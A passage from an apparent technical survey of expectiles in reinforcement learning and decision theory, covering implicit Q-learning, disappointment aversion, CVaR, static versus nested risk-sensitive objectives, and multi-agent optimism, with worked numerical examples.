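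Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid this by never evaluating untried actions. For each state, they learn an upper expectile of the values of the actions in the dataset. Suppose the dataset contains three actions for a state, equally often, with mean returns of 0, 4 and 10. The expectile is their average, 4.67, at τ = 0.5. It rises to 6.31 at τ = 0.7, 8.55 at τ = 0.9 and 9.84 at τ = 0.99, approaching the value of the best action.

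The approximation is poor when the best action is rare. If an action with a value of 10 makes up 1% of the data and all other actions have a value of 0, the 0.9-expectile is only 0.83. A τ closer to 1 would help, but it makes the optimisation harder, so Kostrikov and colleagues chose τ separately for each group of tasks.

The method must average out luck before it takes the expectile. Suppose action A leads with equal chance to a state worth 10 or a state worth nothing, while action B always leads to a state worth 6. Applying the expectile loss with τ = 0.9 directly to the bootstrap targets would give A a value of 9 and B a value of 6. The agent would prefer A, although A is worth only 5 on average. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore train two functions:

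V(s) = the τ-expectile of Q(s, a) over the dataset's actions

Q(s, a) = the mean of r + γV(s′) over the possible next states

Q is now 5 for A and 6 for B. If both actions are equally common in the data, V is 5.9, close to the value of the better action.

In a distributional agent, an optimistic channel predicts the return when random outcomes, which the agent can't control, are favorable. The expectile used by Kostrikov and colleagues is optimistic about the agent's own choice of action. A high estimate is justified in this case because the agent can choose the good action every time. For this reason, they describe their expectile as a very different statistic from those of distributional reinforcement learning.

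Finally, the agent learns a policy by imitating the actions in the dataset, giving more weight to those whose Q is above V. In the robot locomotion tasks, the weight is exp(3(Q − V)), so an action whose Q is 0.5 above V gets about 20 times the weight of one whose Q is 0.5 below.

On nine locomotion datasets, implicit Q-learning averaged 76.9 points, about the same as the best earlier method, CQL, with 77.6. On six datasets in which a simulated ant must navigate a maze, it averaged 63.0 against CQL's 50.6. Few or none of the recordings in the larger mazes show a good route from start to finish, so the agent has to join parts of different recordings. A method that evaluated only the recorded behaviour and then made a single improvement to it averaged 20.9 over the six datasets and scored almost nothing in the medium and large mazes. Implicit Q-learning succeeds because it passes the value of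 the better actions back through many states. Kostrikov and colleagues also found that quantiles worked somewhat less well than expectiles.

Later agents have outscored implicit Q-learning on some of these tasks. On three datasets of a running robot, *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 48.3, 44.5 and 94.7 for implicit Q-learning and 54.4, 49.6 and 101.0 for its own agent. ReBRAC, another method in the comparison, scored higher than both on all three.

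They criticize how such agents turn values into actions. A policy that describes good actions with a single bell curve can fail if the data contain two good options. For example, if some recorded paths pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the action at the middle of the curve leads straight into it. GEM uses a mixture of several bell curves, draws up to about a thousand candidate actions from it and picks the one with the best score. With more candidates, the highest value estimate is more likely to be an overestimate. GEM therefore trains several value networks and lowers an action's score when their estimates of its value differ or when similar actions are rare in the data.

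## What an expectile implies about attitude to risk

A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a decision-maker values as highly as a gamble. A channel's settled value for a gamble can serve as one, because a channel that always receives the same reward settles at that reward, whatever its τ. An agent that chooses by one channel's predictions therefore takes a gamble only when the channel's value for it exceeds the sure alternative.

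Suppose the agent can choose between a sure reward of 3 and a gamble that pays 0, 4 or 10 with equal chance. The gamble's mean is 4.67, so an agent that uses the mean takes it. An agent that uses the channel with τ = 0.2 values the gamble at 2.33 and takes the sure 3. With τ = 0.8, the agent values the gamble at 7.33 and would turn down even a sure 7.

An agent with many channels has no particular attitude to risk until it combines them to choose an action. ER-DQN has both pessimistic and optimistic channels, but it chooses actions by their mean return, so it is risk-neutral. The rest of this section is about an agent that chooses using a single channel.

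### Gul's theory of disappointment aversion

Economists arrived at the same valuations while trying to fix expected utility theory, in which a person gives each outcome a utility and picks the option with the highest mean utility. The theory conflicts with a pattern of choices called the Allais paradox. In one version, many people prefer a sure 30 to an 80% chance of 40, but prefer a 20% chance of 40 to a 25% chance of 30. The second choice divides both winning probabilities in the first by four. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, this also divides both expected utilities by four, so under the theory the preference should not change.

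Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, accounts for the pattern by adding one parameter, β. A person compares each outcome with the value of the gamble itself, and is disappointed by outcomes below that value and elated by outcomes above it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, describe the value as a mean utility in which disappointing outcomes get an additional weight of β. Because the reference point depends on the gamble, a prize of 4 can be disappointing in one gamble and elating in another.

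Bellini and colleagues show that this valuation is an expectile of utility. Gul's value v is the solution of

E[(U − v)⁺] = (1 + β) · E[(v − U)⁺]

where U is the random utility. This is the balance equation of a channel whose rewards are utilities and whose learning rates have the ratio α⁻/α⁺ = 1 + β. Therefore

β = α⁻/α⁺ − 1 = (1 − τ)/τ − 1 = 1/τ − 2

At τ = 0.2, β is 3, so shortfalls count four times as much as gains. At τ = 0.5, β is 0 and the theory reduces to expected utility. At τ = 0.8, β is −0.75, and economists call someone with this value elation seeking.

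We can now check the paradox with utility equal to the payoff. The value of a chance p of winning x is px/(1 + β(1 − p)). With β = 1, the 80% chance of 40 is worth 26.7, less than the sure 30. The 20% chance of 40 is worth 4.44, and the 25% chance of 30 is worth 4.29. Every β above 1/3, or τ below 3/7, gives both preferences. The sure 30 has a large advantage over the 80% chance of 40 because it carries no risk of disappointment. Neither the 20% chance nor the 25% chance has that advantage, since both are likely to disappoint.

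A learner with separate learning rates for positive and negative errors converges to an expectile, so it can make the choices Gul described without feeling any disappointment. It only needs a larger learning rate for negative errors than for positive ones.

### The axiom behind it

Bellini and colleagues also identified the assumption about choices that leads to these valuations. Suppose a person holds one gamble and can add either of two others that they like equally. One of the two disappoints on exactly the same occasions as the gamble they already hold. The assumption is that the person never prefers to add this one, because they would risk being disappointed by both gambles at once.

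For example, suppose a chooser with τ = 0.2 holds a bet that pays 10 if a coin lands heads, and can add either a second bet on heads or the same bet on tails. Each of these is worth 2 on its own. Two bets on heads pay 20 or nothing, which is worth 4 to the chooser, while one bet on each side always pays 10. Both combinations are worth 10 to someone who goes by the mean.

The other, more familiar assumptions are that the person can rank all gambles consistently, prefers more to less, doesn't change their ranking abruptly when rewards change slightly, and cares only about the probabilities of the outcomes. Bellini and colleagues prove that a person who satisfies all the assumptions must rank random rewards by an expectile with β ≥ 0, and that only one β fits. Reversing the axiom gives β ≤ 0. A more general version of the result covers outcomes that aren't money, such as a good or bad day's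 climbing.

### A worst-case reading

A pessimistic expectile is also the mean reward under a worst-case change to the probabilities. Suppose an opponent wants to make the mean as low as possible, and can multiply the odds of any one set of outcomes by 1 + β without changing the relative probabilities of outcomes within the set or of those outside it. Bellini and colleagues prove that the opponent's best choice is the set of disappointing outcomes, and that the resulting mean is the expectile.

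At τ = 0.2, the opponent can multiply the odds of the rewards it chooses by 4. In the running example, it chooses the reward of 0, the only one below the value of 2.33. This raises the odds of that reward from 1 to 2 to 2 to 1, so its probability rises from 1/3 to 2/3. The rewards of 4 and 10 then have probability 1/6 each, and the mean is 4/6 + 10/6 = 2.33, which equals the value. The opponent's other choices give higher means, such as 2.89 for 0 and 4 together and 4.33 for 4 alone. For an optimistic channel, the helper replaces the opponent. At τ = 0.8, it multiplies the odds of the reward of 10 by 4, which gives a mean of 7.33.

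The result doesn't change if the opponent can alter all the probabilities at once, as long as the odds between any two outcomes change by no more than a factor of 1 + β. The value of 2.33 is therefore the lowest mean someone should expect if they trust their probabilities only to within a factor of 4. You can't tell from a person's choices between gambles whether they dislike disappointment or distrust the odds in this way, because both lead to the same valuations.

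### Measuring β from choices

Someone who values gambles by their τ-expectile, with utility proportional to the payoff, is indifferent between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 10 or nothing when the probability of winning is 1 − τ. A chooser with τ = 0.2 needs an 80% chance of winning, one who uses the mean (τ = 0.5) needs 50%, and one with τ = 0.8 needs only 20%. The theory predicts the same probabilities for any other pair of payoffs, if the sure amount is halfway between them.

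If utility is curved, estimating τ this way requires a sure payoff whose utility is halfway between the utilities of the gamble's two outcomes. Using the midpoint in money gives the wrong answer. For example, a person with τ = 0.4 whose utility is the square root of the payoff needs a 78% chance of 100, and otherwise nothing, to match a sure 50, which would suggest τ = 0.22.

Bellini and colleagues describe a way around this that uses three fair coin tosses. For the same person, it works as follows:

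1. Find the sure amount that is as good as a toss between 100 and 0. It is 16.
2. Find the sure amount that is as good as a toss between 100 and 16. It is 40.96.
3. Find the sure amount that is as good as a toss between 16 and 0. It is 2.56.
4. Offer a gamble between 40.96 and 2.56, and adjust the probability of the higher amount until the gamble is as good as a sure 16.

The first amount is halfway in utility between the other two, whatever the utility function. Here the square roots of the three amounts are 4, 6.4 and 1.6. In the last step, the person is indifferent at a probability of 0.6, which correctly gives τ = 0.4 and β = 0.5.

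### What the properties mean for behaviour

Four properties of expectiles have direct consequences for choices. The examples use τ = 0.2:

| Property | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Raising the top reward from 10 to 11 raises the value from 2.33 to 2.50 | The chooser never prefers a gamble that is worse in every case |
| Scales with the stake | Doubling the rewards doubles the value to 4.67 | The size of the stakes doesn't affect which option is better |
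| Shifts with a sure gain | Adding 100 to every reward raises the value to 102.33 | A bonus paid in any event doesn't change the choice |
| Superadditive for τ ≤ 0.5 | Two coin flips that pay 1 or 0 are worth 0.2 each but 0.57 together | The chooser likes to spread bets |

Some common measures of risk are not monotone. For example, a free ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9.95, so a person who subtracts the standard deviation from the mean would pay to avoid it. The channel with τ = 0.2 assigns the ticket a value of 0.25.

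An optimistic channel reverses the last property. At τ = 0.8, the two coin flips are worth 1.43 together, but a single flip for twice the stake is worth 1.6, so the chooser prefers to put everything on one coin.

Financial mathematicians call a valuation coherent if it has all four properties. (They usually measure risk as a reserve against losses, so their signs are reversed.) Quantiles are not coherent. Suppose each of two independent investments has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise pays nothing. A sign-only channel with τ = 0.05 values each at 0. Together, they have an almost 8% chance of at least one loss, so the channel values the pair at −100.

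A valuation should also be elicitable, meaning that there is a loss function whose average is minimized only by the correct value. One can then use the loss to compare forecasts, and a learner can reach the correct value by taking small steps down the slope of the loss. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, proves that among valuations that depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes, the expectiles with τ ≤ 0.5 are the only ones that are both coherent and elicitable. Fabio Bellini and three coauthors independently proved that these expectiles are coherent at about the same time.

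Quantiles are elicitable but not coherent. The value that Kobayashi's exponential update learns is also elicitable but not coherent, because it doesn't scale with the stake. With β set to −0.092, a reward of 0, 4 or 10 is worth 3.93, but doubling the rewards to 0, 8 or 20 raises the value to only 6.58, not 7.86. If a cautious learner adjusts a single estimate to reduce a loss, and its valuations are coherent, it must be learning an expectile.

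### Conditional value at risk

The usual alternative in finance is conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, which is the mean of the worst outcomes up to a chosen share α of the total probability. For the reward of 0, 4 or 10, the CVaR of the worst two thirds is 2, the average of 0 and 4. Unlike an expectile, CVaR doesn't depend on the size of outcomes above its cut-off, so it stays at 2 if the top reward rises from 10 to 40.

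CVaR is coherent but not elicitable, meaning that no loss function has its smallest average at the CVaR for every distribution. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 2, and another gives 0 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise. The worst half of the outcomes averages 2 for both levers. If a fair coin decides which lever is used, the rewards are 0, 2 and 4 with probabilities 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8, and the worst half averages only 1.5. But a loss function with its smallest average at 2 for each lever would also have it at 2 for the mixture, because the average loss for the mixture is the mean of the average losses for the two levers. So no loss function can give the correct CVaR in all three cases. For the same reason, CVaR can't be learned by a single estimate that moves after each reward and settles where its average change is zero.

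If two gambles have the same expectile, a random choice between them has that expectile too, because the balance equation holds for both gambles at that value. Economists call this property betweenness. Bellini and colleagues show that it can replace their own axiom for a person who evaluates gambles by a worst case over probabilities.

An agent can still learn CVaR by keeping two estimates, as in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (Luo and Delage, 2026). The first estimate, q, learns the α-quantile. The second changes more slowly, moving towards q − (q − R)⁺/α after each reward R. In the example, where α = 2/3 and q = 4, the rewards 0, 4 and 10 give targets of −2, 4 and 4, which average 2. Learning an expectile requires only one estimate, updated using its own prediction error.

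Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice*, nevertheless see too little reason for banks to replace CVaR with expectiles. They worry that expectiles can make a concentrated portfolio look diversified. Suppose one investment pays 0, 0 and 9 in three equally likely states of the economy, and another pays 0, 9 and 9. The two never move in opposite directions. At τ = 0.2 their expectiles are 1 and 3, but the expectile of the combined portfolio is 4.5, which is more than the sum of 4, so the portfolio looks diversified. The CVaR of the worst two thirds is 0 and 4.5 separately and 4.5 together, so it shows no benefit from combining them.

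This is a fair objection from a bank regulator's point of view. It matters less when the expectile is used to describe disappointment, because in the middle state the second investment does make up for the disappointing result of the first.

### Curved utility

Expected utility theory explains caution by assuming that each additional unit of reward adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the payoff, the gamble on 0, 4 or 10 has a mean utility of 1.72, the same as a sure 2.96. Someone with this utility function would therefore take a sure 3 over the gamble, as the pessimistic channel does, so this choice doesn't distinguish the two.

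A single choice from a set of options that includes all mixtures of its members cannot show whether a person is disappointment-averse or maximises expected utility. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a disappointment-averse person's choice from such a set is also the best choice for some expected-utility maximiser with a more sharply curved utility function. That function has a kink at the value of the chosen gamble. The kink may have to be somewhere else for another choice, so one has to compare several choices to tell the two kinds of person apart.

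The following table does this for three choosers. The exponential utility is −exp(−0.3x), where x is the payoff.

| Gamble (equal chances) | Sure amount | τ = 0.2 | Square-root utility | Exponential utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 or 10 | 3 | Sure | Sure | Sure |
| 100, 104 or 110 | 103 | Sure | Gamble | Sure |
| 0, 0.4 or 1 | 0.3 | Sure | Sure | Gamble |

A person with square-root utility becomes less cautious when every payoff rises by 100, and one with exponential utility becomes less cautious when the stakes shrink. Under expected utility theory, certainty equivalents can both shift with a sure gain and scale with the stake only if utility is linear, which makes the person risk-neutral. A cautious person whose certainty equivalents do both is therefore not maximising expected utility. They could be using CVaR, which also has both properties, and the betweenness test would distinguish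 CVaR from an expectile.

The contrast is clearest for small bets. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, considers a person who always turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, however wealthy they are. If curved utility explains this, a dollar must lose at least an eleventh of its value to them each time they become $21 richer. After gaining about $880, they would value another dollar at no more than 2% of its original value. By the same reasoning, someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

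Someone who chooses by expectile doesn't have this problem. They accept a 50-50 bet whenever the gain is more than (1 + β) times the loss. With β = 0.2, they refuse to risk losing $100 to win $110, but they will risk losing $1,000 to win $1,250.

Rabin also discusses a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who refused one even bet of losing $100 or gaining $200 but was willing to take 100 of them. Under expected utility theory, someone who would refuse the single bet over a wide enough range of wealth would also refuse the 100. With an expectile at τ = 0.3, a single bet is worth −$10 and the total of 100 independent bets is worth about $4,500, so someone who considers the total would make the same choices as the colleague. Someone who evaluates each bet separately would refuse all of them, and sequences of decisions raise similar problems.

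### Objections

The same properties that protect expectiles from Rabin's argument make them insensitive to wealth. An agent that applies an expectile directly to money is as cautious after winning a fortune as before, and treats the risk of losing a house as a larger version of the risk of losing a coin. But Rabin thinks the diminishing value of extra money probably explains much of people's aversion to large financial risks. Expectiles also ignore needs, so no fixed τ would make an animal choose a sure 5 when it needs 4 and a gamble on 10 or nothing when it needs 8. Gul's full theory can account for wealth and needs through the utility function, but then there are two sources of caution to measure.

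A related objection is that a channel learns an expectile of the reward signal it receives, so equal learning rates can also produce caution if the brain compresses large rewards before it computes prediction errors. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* shows in simulations that nonlinear reward coding alone can produce varied attitudes to risk. Studies of human choices have compared the two explanations. *DYT1 dystonia increases risk taking in humans* found that asymmetric learning fitted better, while *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences* found that a model with both fitted best.

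The speed of learning could help to distinguish a curved utility function from asymmetric learning rates. Suppose a lever always pays 4, then switches to always paying 10, and later switches back. If we measure estimates in units of utility, a learner with equal rates closes the same fraction of the gap on each pull whether the payout has risen or fallen. A pessimistic channel closes the gap faster after the payout falls than after it rises.

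The account of small bets also depends on whether a person evaluates a bet alone or together with other risks. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) point out that theories like Gul's imply substantial aversion to any risk, but this holds only if the person considers the risk on its own. Take a chooser with τ = 0.4 who already faces an even chance of receiving $10,000 or nothing, which is worth $4,000 to them. An independent even bet of losing $100 or gaining $110 is worth −$16 on its own. Added to the larger risk, it raises the total value by $5, its mean, because it never changes whether the overall result is above or below $4,000, so the chooser should accept it.

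Most people face larger risks than a $100 bet, so expectiles explain their caution about such a bet only if people ignore those larger risks when they decide. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2006) shows that arguments like Rabin's also apply to many alternatives to expected utility.

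## Risk attitudes of agents that act over many steps

An agent with several channels has an attitude to risk only once a rule turns the channels' values into choices. The same values can lead to cautious choices under one rule and bold choices under another.

### From channels to choices

Suppose an agent can take a sure 4 or the gamble that pays 0, 4 or 10 with equal chance. Its channels with τ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 value the gamble at 2.33, 4.67 and 7.33, and all three value the sure reward at 4. Here are three possible rules:

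| Rule | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Use the τ = 0.5 channel | 4.67 | Gamble |
| Average the three channels | 4.78 | Gamble |
| Weight them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, from pessimistic to optimistic | 3.53 | Sure 4 |

The plain average of the channels differs from the mean, so an agent that used the plain average would take the gamble even over a sure 4.7.

A weighted rule also differs from choosing by a single, more pessimistic channel. For this gamble, the weights give the same value as a channel with τ = 0.34, but for a lever that pays 10 or nothing, the weights give 3.5 and that channel gives 3.4.

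An agent with several channels can change its attitude to risk by reweighting them, without further learning. This works well for a single choice. When more choices follow, the new weights may change those too, but the channels still estimate returns under the old policy.

### One channel with a risk parameter

The simplest risk-sensitive agent has one biased estimate for each action in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a version of Q-learning with a parameter κ that sets the agent's attitude to risk. (It has nothing to do with the κ of the Huber loss.) Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the weights from the two researchers' fuller treatment of 2002. With these weights, the update is

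Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(1 − κ)δ if δ > 0

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(1 + κ)δ if δ ≤ 0

where δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), and the maximum is over the next state's actions. This is the two-rate rule with τ = (1 − κ)/2. At κ = 0 it is ordinary Q-learning, and at κ = 0.6 it has τ = 0.2. Each target uses the agent's own biased estimate for the next state, so the agent learns nested expectiles.

Shen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge with probability 1 to the values of the best policy under this nested measure. Unlike the theorem of Bellini and colleagues, their result covers bootstrap targets. It requires finitely many states and actions, γ below 1, and learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state.

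Their proof covers any strictly increasing function of the prediction error whose slope stays between two positive limits. The two-rate rule has slopes 1 − κ and 1 + κ, so it qualifies for any κ strictly between −1 and 1. Kobayashi's exponential update also uses a strictly increasing function, but its slope has no such limits, so the proof applies only if one modifies the function for extreme errors.

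As κ approaches 1, the value of an action approaches the lowest target it can produce. Heger had already developed a form of Q-learning for this worst-case criterion in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994). The criterion ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million disaster counts as much as a certain one. In the running example, the worst-case value of the gamble is 0, so the agent would prefer a sure 0.01.

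Near this limit, an estimate that has fallen too low also takes a long time to recover. At κ = 0.98, a negative error has 99 times the effect of a positive error of the same size, and at κ = 1 a positive error would have no effect, so the estimate could never rise.

### The whole return or one step at a time

To be cautious over many steps, an agent could maximise either a static expectile of its total return or a nested expectile. The nested expectile is more pessimistic for the same τ, as in the example of the two coin flips. The two objectives can also lead to different actions.

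Suppose a fair coin pays 10 or nothing. The agent then chooses between a sure 4 and a second flip for 10 or nothing. There are four possible plans, and their static expectiles at τ = 0.2 are:

| After winning the first flip | After losing it | Value before the first flip |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | Sure 4 | 6.00 |
| Flip again | Sure 4 | 6.20 |
| Sure 4 | Flip again | 5.43 |
| Flip again | Flip again | 5.71 |

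The best plan is to flip again only after a win. The total will then be 10 or 20, and both are better than expected at the start, so the second flip can't cause disappointment and only its mean of 5 matters.

After winning the first flip, however, an agent that applies the same expectile to what remains values the second flip at 2, so it takes the sure 4 instead. It abandons its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. To carry out the plan, the agent would have to commit to it in advance or keep judging its choices from the starting point.

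The agent would also have to remember the result of the first flip, even though that result has no effect on the options it now faces. Luo and Delage note that the best policy depends on history for most static risk measures. The exceptions are the mean, the best case and the worst case.

Nested expectiles avoid both problems. The agent values the second stage at 4, whatever happened before, and the whole game at 6. When it reaches the second stage, it still chooses the sure 4.

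The drawback of this consistency is that pessimism builds up. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (Patel, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for rewards that follow a bell curve, the expectile is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation that depends only on τ. At τ = 0.2 the multiple is −0.55. If a job's daily pay follows such a curve, independently each day, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, the nested value of each day is 1 − 0.55 × 5 = −1.75, so a nested agent refuses the job however long it lasts. A static agent subtracts 0.55 times the standard deviation of the total pay. That standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of days, so the static agent accepts a job of eight days or more.

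A nested agent's caution depends on how its designer divides time into steps. If the job pays four times a day, with the same daily mean and standard deviation, the nested value of a day falls from −1.75 to about −4.5. A value of τ that suits daily decisions may therefore make the agent far too cautious when it decides hourly. Discounting limits how much the penalty can accumulate. With γ = 0.99, the nested penalty for an endless series of independent risks is at most 100 times the penalty for one step, while the static penalty is at most about 7 times.

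The appropriate measure depends on what matters to the agent's user. A pension saver who cares about the final sum would want the static expectile. The nested expectile suits someone who has to bear the result of each step, or who can't rely on themselves to follow a plan later.

Nested expectiles are also easier to learn because they can be updated from a single transition, whereas static expectiles require complete returns or an accurate return distribution. Even with a perfect return distribution, an agent that chose by its τ = 0.2 channel at every state would take the sure 4 after a win and miss the best static plan. Two papers from 2026 develop algorithms for the two objectives.

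### A policy gradient for the static expectile

Patel and colleagues use a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly. The policy's parameters θ determine the probability of each action in each state. The agent plays a batch of complete episodes, then changes θ to make the actions from good episodes more likely. The paper uses costs, where lower is better, so its expectile level ν corresponds to τ = 1 − ν for rewards.

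To find the right direction for θ, they start from the balance equation. Let G be an episode's return and V the static expectile, and let w be τ when G is above V and 1 − τ when it is below. The average of w(G − V) is then zero. A small change in θ makes some episodes more likely and others less, which upsets the balance, and V must move to restore it. Working out how far gives

gradient of V = E[w(G − V) × score] / E[w]

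The score of an episode is the direction in θ that most increases the probability of the actions taken. The algorithm estimates V from the batch, then estimates both averages.

For example, suppose three episodes have returns of 0, 4 and 10. The following numbers multiply their scores at τ = 0.2 and in REINFORCE, the standard policy gradient method for the mean return, when it uses the average return as its point of comparison:

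| Return | Expectile, τ = 0.2 | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.56 | −1.56 |
| 4 | +0.28 | −0.22 |
| 10 | +1.28 | +1.78 |

The pessimistic agent makes the actions that led to the return of 4 more likely, whereas the ordinary agent makes them less likely. The pessimistic agent also learns less from the return of 10.

Patel and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated expectile shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of episodes, and that no method can improve on this rate in general. This bound can be loose. For the gamble on 0, 4 or 10 at τ = 0.2, the bound on the typical error after 100 samples is 1.9, but the actual error is about 0.35.

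The full algorithm approaches a policy where the gradient is close to zero. This policy may not be the best one, or even better than all similar policies. Progress can also be slow, because halving the guaranteed upper bound on the squared gradient takes about eight times as many episodes.

The first test had three decisions in a row. At each, one action had a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other had a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With two decisions left and γ = 0.9, the steadier action is better at both if the expectile level τ is 0.23 or less, and the riskier action is better at both if τ is 0.24 or more. The algorithm found the best policy at every level tested.

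This example also illustrates time inconsistency. At τ = 0.25, the best static plan at the start is to take the riskier action all three times, but when only one decision is left, the steadier action has the higher expectile. A nested agent with the same τ would take the steadier action every time. The policies in the paper depend only on the current state, so they can't adjust to earlier rewards unless the state records them. In the coin game, the best such policy would be worth 6.00 instead of 6.20.

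Patel and colleagues then tested three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, hopping on one leg, and balancing a pole on a cart. Here are the mean returns, with the standard deviations across test episodes:

| Method | Reacher | Hopper | Inverted Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −28.5 ± 3.6 | 340 ± 130 | 997.9 ± 39.0 |
| Mean minus a penalty for variance | −20.8 ± 2.8 | 431 ± 137 | 998.3 ± 24.7 |
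| CVaR (worst 10%) | −28.1 ± 3.7 | 350 ± 167 | 965.0 ± 147.9 |
| Expectile, τ = 0.1 | −20.5 ± 2.8 | 1,055 ± 656 | 999.6 ± 11.3 |

The expectile agent had the highest mean return on all three tasks, which is odd for a method that gives up mean return for safety. REINFORCE optimizes mean return directly, so it must have stopped at a poor policy, as the paper states for Hopper. The results therefore suggest that the asymmetric weights helped the search for a good policy. Patel and colleagues suspect this too, but have no theoretical explanation for it. The evidence for caution is weaker, because the agent combined the highest mean with a much smaller spread only on Inverted Pendulum.

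### An actor-critic for nested expectiles

Luo and Delage optimise nested expectiles with an actor-critic method, which trains a policy (the actor) and value estimates (the critic) together. The critic learns with the two-rate rule, and its target is the reward plus γ times the average value of the next state's actions, weighted by how often the policy chooses each one.

Because the agent takes the average here, it doesn't treat its own random choices as a risk. Suppose the next state has two actions worth 0 and 10, and the agent is still choosing between them at random. The average is 5, while the 0.2-expectile is 2, so an agent that used the expectile would avoid states where it was still experimenting.

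Training the actor is harder. A pessimistic expectile equals the mean under a worst-case change to the probabilities, so the exact gradient depends on episodes that follow the changed probabilities, and the agent never experiences these. Luo and Delage use a simpler update that holds the critic's values fixed and, in each state, shifts probability towards the actions with higher values.

This provably leads to the best policy when the agent has a separate entry for every state and action, knows the exact values of its current policy, and takes small enough steps. The proof relies on expectiles being monotone. If the policy improves in one state, the targets for earlier states rise or stay the same, so their expectiles can't fall. No value decreases, and the policy keeps improving until no better action remains. The proof no longer applies with neural networks and estimated values.

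The update covers all the actions in a state, including those the agent didn't take, so the agent can reuse old experience and learn faster. The static method of Patel and colleagues needs a new batch of episodes after each change to the policy.

The experiments used four tasks in which a cautious policy is easy to recognise. The first was a maze where each step gives a reward of −1 and the shortest route crosses a square with a random reward that averages about −1 but ranges from −20 to 20. In the second, the agent walks beside a cliff and sometimes slips. In both, the expectile agent (τ = 0.05) and a CVaR version learned to take the longer, safer route, and they learned it faster than an earlier expectile method that could not reuse old experience.

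In the third task, the agent had to land a spacecraft, and each step in the right half of the screen added random noise to the reward, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 3. With τ = 0.3, the expectile agent spent more time in the noise-free left half than a risk-neutral agent did, and the average of its worst three returns out of 15 was higher. The CVaR version was harder to tune and performed slightly worse than the risk-neutral agent, and the earlier expectile method failed to learn a reasonable policy. In the fourth task, balancing a pole, both new agents again learned to spend more time where the rewards were not noisy.

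A nested objective penalizes noise especially heavily when it occurs at every step. At τ = 0.3, each noisy step lowers the nested value by about 1, so 200 of them lower it by about 200 points without discounting. They would lower a static expectile by only about 14. The experiments show that the agent learns to avoid risk at each step, but an agent that applied the expectile to the total score might reasonably fly through the noise.

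### Optimism when several agents learn

An agent's optimism can affect other agents' behavior as well as its own. Bergerot, Romanczuk and Barfuss (2026), in *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied this with agents that represent the return distribution with 29 fixed bins rather than learned expectiles. In each state, their optimistic agent multiplies the probabilities of all returns above its mean return by a weight greater than 1, rescales the distribution so that the probabilities add up to 1, and takes the mean of the new distribution. The researchers replaced random learning with its average course so that they could calculate exactly where each agent ends up.

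For a choice between two levers that pay 1 or −1, they prove that this weight has the same effect as the ratio α⁺/α⁻ in the two-rate rule. The weight that led to the best choices was about 5 when the levers won 30% and 10% of the time, and about 0.2, which is pessimistic, when they won 90% and 70% of the time.

The expectile formula for all-or-nothing rewards explains why. An unbiased agent values the two poor levers at −0.4 and −0.8, a gap of 0.4, and a weight of 5 widens this gap to 0.65. For the two rich levers, the same weight shrinks the gap from 0.4 to 0.11. The agents choose probabilistically and are more likely to pick the better lever when the gap is larger. An agent that always took the lever with the higher estimated value would choose correctly with any of these weights.

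The Stag Hunt is a game in which two players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In the study, a cooperator gets 3 if the other player cooperates and −2 otherwise, while a defector gets 1 or 0. If each player expects the other to cooperate half of the time, both actions have a mean payoff of 0.5 in a single round. With a weight of 4, cooperating is worth 2.0 and defecting 0.8, which are the 0.8-expectiles of the payoffs. With a weight of ¼, the values are −1.0 and 0.2. Starting from even odds, two optimists therefore learned to cooperate and two pessimists learned to defect.

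In the prisoner's dilemma, both players always ended up defecting, however optimistic they were. Defecting earns a higher reward whatever the other player does, so an agent that used expectiles would also defect, at any τ.

In the last task, a single agent chose between a risky reward of 1 and a safe reward of 0.5. The risky action had a 20% chance of leading to a barren state that was slow to recover from. Optimists took more risks, as expected. With some settings, the agent's final behaviour also depended on how it started, even when it was unbiased. Bergerot and colleagues traced this to the bins in their representation, since an ordinary agent with exact mean values always reached the same policy. They suggest that the effect could explain habits in people, but it does not follow from optimism or expectiles.

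Distributional agents that apply a risk bias only when they choose an action are expected to differ from learners with two learning rates when a task has several states. The two-rate rule applies the bias at every prediction error, so the bias accumulates from step to step. The distributional agents instead pass an undistorted distribution between states.

### Upper expectiles and exploration

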